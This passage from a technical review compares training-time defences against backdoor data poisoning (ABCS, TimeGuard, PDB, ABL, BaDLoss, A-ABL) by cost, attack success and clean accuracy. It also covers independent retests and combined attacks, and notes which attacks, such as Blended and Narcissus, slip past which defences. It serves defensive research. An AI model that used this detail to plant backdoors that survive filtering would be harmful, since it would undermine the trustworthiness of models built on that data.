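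The second stage increases uncertainty by softening the labels. With ten classes, the target is 19% for the labelled class and 9% for each of the others. Softened labels give training a fixed goal, unlike ABL's gradient ascent. They also widen the gap between uncertain clean images and poisoned ones, which matters most for attacks that networks learn slowly, such as WaNet.

The next table compares the measured times with estimates made by counting passes. The estimates assume that undefended training also lasts 200 epochs, that each selection epoch needs two extra forward passes, and that as many images have softened labels as are in the coreset. The coreset sizes come from tests with the Blended attack.

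| Dataset | Share of images kept | Estimated time relative to no defence | Measured time relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Traffic signs | 33% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 82% | 1.37 | 1.25 |

ABCS was slightly faster than undefended training on CIFAR-10 and a quarter faster on traffic signs. On Tiny ImageNet it saved less time because it had to keep more of the data. When Zhao and Wressnegger changed the cut-off to include misclassified images, the Tiny ImageNet coreset shrank to 49% of the data, but clean accuracy fell from 61.1% to 38.5% because the coreset no longer contained enough information.

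In Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 tests, the method saved computation without weakening protection. Across eight attacks at a 5% poisoning rate (for the clean-label attack, half of the target class), attacks succeeded 1.84% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was 94.38%, compared with 94.41% without a defence. Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack was the most successful, at 5.71%, and about 150 of its 2,500 poisoned images remained in the coreset. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that this result leaves room for improvement and that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

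### TimeGuard's short extra stage

*TimeGuard* (2026) limits computation differently, by training its auxiliary model only briefly. The method protects models that forecast several related series, called channels, such as readings from different traffic sensors. An attacker may alter only some channels, so discarding a whole time window would also discard clean readings. TimeGuard therefore screens each channel in each window separately and leaves the suspect ones out of the loss.

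TimeGuard begins with a small pool of readings that pass two tests. For the first, it trains a backcaster, which has the same design as the forecaster but predicts earlier readings from later ones. The attacker's rule links a trigger to the readings that follow it and usually doesn't work in reverse, so a low backcasting loss suggests clean data. The second test favours windows far from their nearest neighbours, because poisoned windows tend to resemble one another closely. As training continues, TimeGuard uses the forecasting loss and the distances to expand the pool to half of the data.

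The backcaster trains for 10 epochs and the forecaster for 100, so adding the backcaster should increase computation by about 10%. The table gives average training times for three forecasting models on PEMS03, a set of traffic measurements. ESTI is another defence that relies on training losses.

| Defence | Seconds | Relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,134 | 1.00 |
| ABL | 1,395 | 0.65 |
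| PDB | 3,073 | 1.44 |
| TimeGuard | 3,372 | 1.58 |
| ESTI | 9,054 | 4.24 |

TimeGuard's overhead was 58%, so most of it must come from something other than the backcaster. The most likely cause is the distance calculation, which TimeGuard repeats whenever it updates the pool. With 10,000 windows, comparing every pair takes about 50 million comparisons per channel. Doubling the number of windows quadruples the work, so the overhead could be larger on longer series. Leaving suspect channels out of the loss saves little computation, because the network still has to process the rest of the window.

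Slower defences didn't always protect better. ABL was the fastest and ESTI the slowest, and neither gave much protection on this dataset. TimeGuard moved forecasts on triggered inputs much further from the attacker's target. Under the BackTime attack, whose trigger varies between windows, the average distance rose from 14.2 to 39.3. Ordinary forecasting error rose only from 17.6 to 18.0, but on another dataset, ETTm1, it rose by 14% under the same attack.

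The TimeGuard study tried two values for each of two settings. A defender who tested all four combinations would need about 6.3 times the computation of one undefended training run. But TimeGuard adds no computation once the model is trained, whereas a defence that checks inputs adds some to every prediction. In the same study, STRIP, which checks inputs, raised the time for 200 forecasts from 2.5 to 278 seconds.

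### What a twofold overhead means in practice

The figures below are hypothetical. They assume that a defence doubles the total computation and that one GPU costs $3 an hour.

| | Small fine-tune | Large pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 10,000 |
| Time without a defence | 3 hours | 60 days |
| GPU-hours without a defence | 24 | 14.4 million |
| Cost without a defence | $72 | $43.2 million |
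| Extra cost of the defence | $72 | $43.2 million |

For the small fine-tune, the defender waits another three hours and pays another $72. Even DBD's twelvefold cost would come to only $864. The company running the large pretraining job would have to train for another 60 days, find another 10,000 GPUs, or keep to its budget and train on half as much text. Using less text would probably make the model less capable, even if the defence worked perfectly.

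Coreset selection wouldn't avoid this extra computation. ABCS offsets its 50 preparatory epochs by using fewer images in each of the 200 that follow. Large pretraining runs usually go through most of their text only once, so they have no later epochs in which to make up the difference. Even a single forward pass through all the text with the full model would take about 4.8 million GPU-hours, or $14.4 million.

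A company could screen the text with a smaller model instead. One with a tenth as many weights would cost about $4.3 million to train on the same text, but the screening would work only if it learned the same backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that models of very different sizes learned a backdoor from about the same number of poisoned documents, which makes this approach more plausible, though they didn't test it as a defence.

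## How the defences perform in independent tests

Developers usually test their own defences, and most published retests come from people proposing a competing defence. In their November 2025 study, Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers from leading security and AI conferences, then retested 15 defences under the same conditions without proposing a new one.

The usual tests are narrow. In one survey, about 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an attacker who knew about the defence. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

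The retests covered MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The poisoning rates were 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses one pattern optimised to mislead a network on any image. Every defence ran with the default settings in its developers' code. The study classifies six of the defences as acting during training: spectral signatures, ABL, CBD, PDB, Trap and Replace, and a 2024 method called Reback.

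### Attack success and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100

The first table gives attack success on CIFAR-100 at each poisoning rate, averaged over attacks and networks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average.

| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| CBD | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% |
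| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |

The second table gives clean accuracy in the same tests. Undefended networks trained on clean data averaged 79.9%.

| Defence | No poison | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 79.9% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 53.1% | 17.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.6% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 53.6% | 57.9% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
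| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 53.3% | 48.4% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 48.0% | 59.9% | 46.4% | 40.6% |

Abad and colleagues found that PDB and NAD, a post-training method, best combined high clean accuracy with low attack success. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10%. On CIFAR-100, it did well only in comparison with other defences, as attacks still succeeded between a fifth and slightly more than a third of the time. PDB's developers had measured an average attack success of 0.71% on CIFAR-10.

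The average hides large differences between attacks. PDB kept the attack success rate of the simpler triggers to 1% or less, but it did not stop Narcissus. Narcissus alters only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't contribute to the averages at 5% and 20% poisoning. That is probably why PDB seems to do better at those higher rates.

Spectral signatures performed much worse as the poisoning rate rose. Some attacks also become stronger with more poison, so the defence isn't responsible for the whole decline. The tests used CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker changes labels, a rate of 0.5% adds 250 poisoned images to the target class, which is a third of the enlarged class. At 1% they make up half of it, and at 20% about 95%. The method's theory requires the poisoned images to be a minority of their class, so most of these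 tests were outside the conditions it was designed for. The same rates would be far less of a problem on a dataset with ten classes.

ABL's fall to 17.9% clean accuracy is harder to explain. In its developers' own tests on CIFAR-10, it lost only about two to five percentage points with half the data poisoned. Its unlearning step is a likely cause, because a learning rate that is safe for one network and dataset may be too high for another.

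Trap and Replace's performance depended heavily on the network. Attacks succeeded about 7% of the time with DenseNet-121, which had a clean accuracy of about 63%, and about 51% of the time with the vision transformer.

### The collapse on ImageNet-1K

Hardly any of the defences remained usable on ImageNet-1K. PDB didn't finish, and Reback's networks had a clean accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance level with 1,000 classes. Undefended networks trained on clean data had a clean accuracy of about 69% on average. The table includes Metasift, which selects a clean subset before training.

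| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 0.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 69.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CBD | 31.2% | 32.3% | 20.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.1% | 14.0% | 83.5% |
| Trap and Replace | 14.7% | 14.5% | 1.6% |
| Metasift | 70.9% | 71.0% | 0.1% |

ABL's zero attack success does not show that the defence works here, because the network classifies hardly any images correctly. At a poisoning rate of 20%, attack success was 100% and clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same scores a network would get by assigning every image to the target class.

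Spectral signatures had lower accuracy on clean data than on poisoned data, so poison can't be the main reason for the low accuracy. Default settings that don't suit the dataset, or a few failed runs, seem more likely causes. Metasift shows that a defence can work at this scale, but it wasn't reliable either. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was below 13% at every poisoning rate.

### Clean data and repeated runs

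On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, ABL did not reduce accuracy, but PDB reduced it by about 8 percentage points, spectral signatures by 11, Trap and Replace by 25, CBD by 36 and Reback by 51. Zhu and colleagues also found in their retest that CBD did badly on clean data.

Abad and colleagues also ran one test ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. This variation matters because a defender normally trains the final model once. If a defence stops the attack completely in eight runs and fails completely in two, the average attack success rate is 20%, but the rate for each model is either 0% or 100%.

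Some of the variation between published results may come from which images the attacker happens to poison. Wu and colleagues report that attack success often fluctuates when they repeat a test, because each run poisons a different random set of images. The choice of images made a clear difference at a poisoning rate of 1% but little at 10%.

### Are default settings a fair test?

Abad and colleagues consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences. A developer could reasonably object that nobody would deploy an ImageNet model with 0.1% accuracy without first trying other settings.

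A defender can't tune a defence to reduce the success of an unknown attack, which is the usual argument for testing with default settings, but can tune it for clean accuracy using a small set of trusted images. Default settings are therefore a harsher test of clean accuracy than of attack success. A user of ABL would notice its collapse, but a user of spectral signatures on CIFAR-100 might see a moderate loss of accuracy and never learn that the backdoor had survived.

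A defender who tunes for clean accuracy may choose settings that restore it by weakening the defence, and would see only the improved accuracy. Planting a known trigger and tuning against it would help somewhat, but the best settings for one attack can fail against another, as Gao and colleagues found with ABL's threshold.

### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues published the journal version of their benchmark, BackdoorBench, in August 2025. It includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and results for 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, network and poisoning rate. The main evaluation tests 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

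Its results support two of the findings above. On CIFAR-10, attacks against spectral signatures, activation clustering, DBD and the sensitivity method mostly succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose. Wu and colleagues attribute this to filtering, since a filter is likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them. Most defences also did noticeably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes.

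Most defences could remove BadNets, but most struggled on all four datasets against Blended, one of the oldest attacks. Even when a defence stopped the attack, recovering the true class of a triggered image became harder as the number of classes grew.

BackdoorBench is less useful for judging recent in-training defences, because the three it classifies as in-training (ABL, DBD and the sensitivity method) date from 2021 and 2022. It is also not fully independent, because its leader, Baoyuan Wu, helped to develop DBD, the sensitivity method and PDB.

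### Several attacks on one dataset

All these tests use one attack at a time, but a dataset collected from the web could contain poison from several attackers, or several kinds from one. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024, later presented at ICLR 2025), Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues tested seven attacks together on CIFAR-10 and six on traffic signs. Each attack had its own target class, and no image carried two triggers. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic signs.

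The network learned several backdoors at once with little loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.8%, about the same as with a single attack. Some attacks also worked better in combination. On traffic signs, a one-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time alone, but 93% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suspect that a patch in the same corner made the network more sensitive to that area.

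The table gives average attack success.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, seven attacks | Traffic signs, one attack | Traffic signs, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20% | 81.12% | 74.41% | 89.24% |
| Activation clustering | 66.25% | 83.23% | 59.50% | 88.84% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.69% | 46.36% | 50.87% | 80.79% |
| ABL (modified) | 81.34% | 63.87% | 45.45% | 86.20% |
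| BaDLoss | 4.02% | 7.98% | 32.70% | 10.29% |

Spectral signatures held the success rate of one faint whole-image pattern to 1.9% when it was the only attack, but the same attack succeeded 99.8% of the time in the combined test. The method discarded 15% of the data, nearly twice the total amount of poison, so it could have removed every poisoned image, but it must have ranked many of them too low to be discarded.

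The ABL results need more caution because they test how the method finds poisoned images but not how it unlearns them. Alex and colleagues found unlearning unstable, so they discarded the 15% of images with the lowest losses and retrained instead. The original version might have a different problem with several attacks at once. The 500 images it isolates on CIFAR-10 could all carry the trigger that the network learns fastest, and unlearning that trigger might leave the other six intact.

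Their own defence, BaDLoss, drops the assumption that networks learn poison faster than clean data, because some of the attacks they tested were slower to learn. The defender supplies 250 trusted images, trains a network for 30 epochs and records every image's loss after each epoch. These losses form the image's trajectory. BaDLoss compares each trajectory with the 50 most similar trusted ones, discards the 40% of images whose trajectories differ most, and trains a new network on the rest.

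Discarding so much data lowered clean accuracy to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on traffic signs in the combined tests. Alex and colleagues warn that rare classes may be affected most, because their trajectories are less stable. Some attacks also succeeded despite the defence, including one that alters an image's frequencies, which worked 49% of the time on traffic signs.

### Combining backdoor defence with adversarial training

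A defender may also want protection against adversarial examples, which can fool a network that has no backdoor. The standard method is adversarial training, which looks for the small change to each image that raises the loss most and trains on the changed image:

minimise the average of [largest loss(x + δ, y) over all small changes δ]

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested whether adversarial training also stops backdoors. They let each pixel value change by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. On CIFAR-10, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned, the Blended attack succeeded 3.4% of the time and WaNet 3.6%, but BadNets succeeded 100% of the time. Small pixel changes can disrupt a faint pattern spread over the image but can't hide a bold patch like the one BadNets uses, so the network learns the patch as an especially reliable clue to the label.

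Their own method, A-ABL, uses this difference:

1. It trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs on all the data.
2. It makes a very small adversarial change to every training image, discards the images whose labels the network still predicts confidently, and keeps the rest.
3. It trains a new network on the remaining images with adversarial training.

With BadNets, the second step kept 82% of the images and reduced the poisoned share from 10% to 0.13%. With Blended, it removed too little poison to help, and ordinary training on the remaining images gave an attack success rate of 99.95%. Adversarial training reduced this to 2.6%.

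The table gives average and highest attack success over seven attacks. The other defences used their developers' settings.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: highest | Traffic signs: average | Traffic signs: highest | Tiny ImageNet: average | Tiny ImageNet: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 11.23% | 55.81% | 44.14% | 100% | 14.53% | 99.99% |
| DBD | 61.09% | 99.99% | 42.69% | 99.98% | 99.75% | 100% |
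| Sensitivity | 25.42% | 99.72% | 22.47% | 67.26% | 23.24% | 97.63% |
| CBD | 16.41% | 69.10% | 35.06% | 99.36% | 2.87% | 17.54% |
| Adversarial training | 59.19% | 100% | 55.35% | 100% | 58.21% | 99.87% |
| A-ABL | 3.00% | 6.88% | 1.29% | 3.27% | 1.83% | 5.27% |

Each of the four older defences failed badly on at least one dataset. CBD's 99.36% on traffic signs also appears in the same pair's later paper on HARVEY, so the two papers probably share that result and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

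In tests by its own developers, A-ABL had the lowest average attack success on every dataset, but it reduced clean accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 91.3% to 93.0% for the four older defences. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 41.3%, compared with 56.4% for the sensitivity method. Nearly all of this loss comes from adversarial training, which on its own gave 83.5% and 41.6%. A team that already uses adversarial training would therefore lose little accuracy by adding A-ABL's filter, and without the filter it would have almost no protection against a patch trigger.
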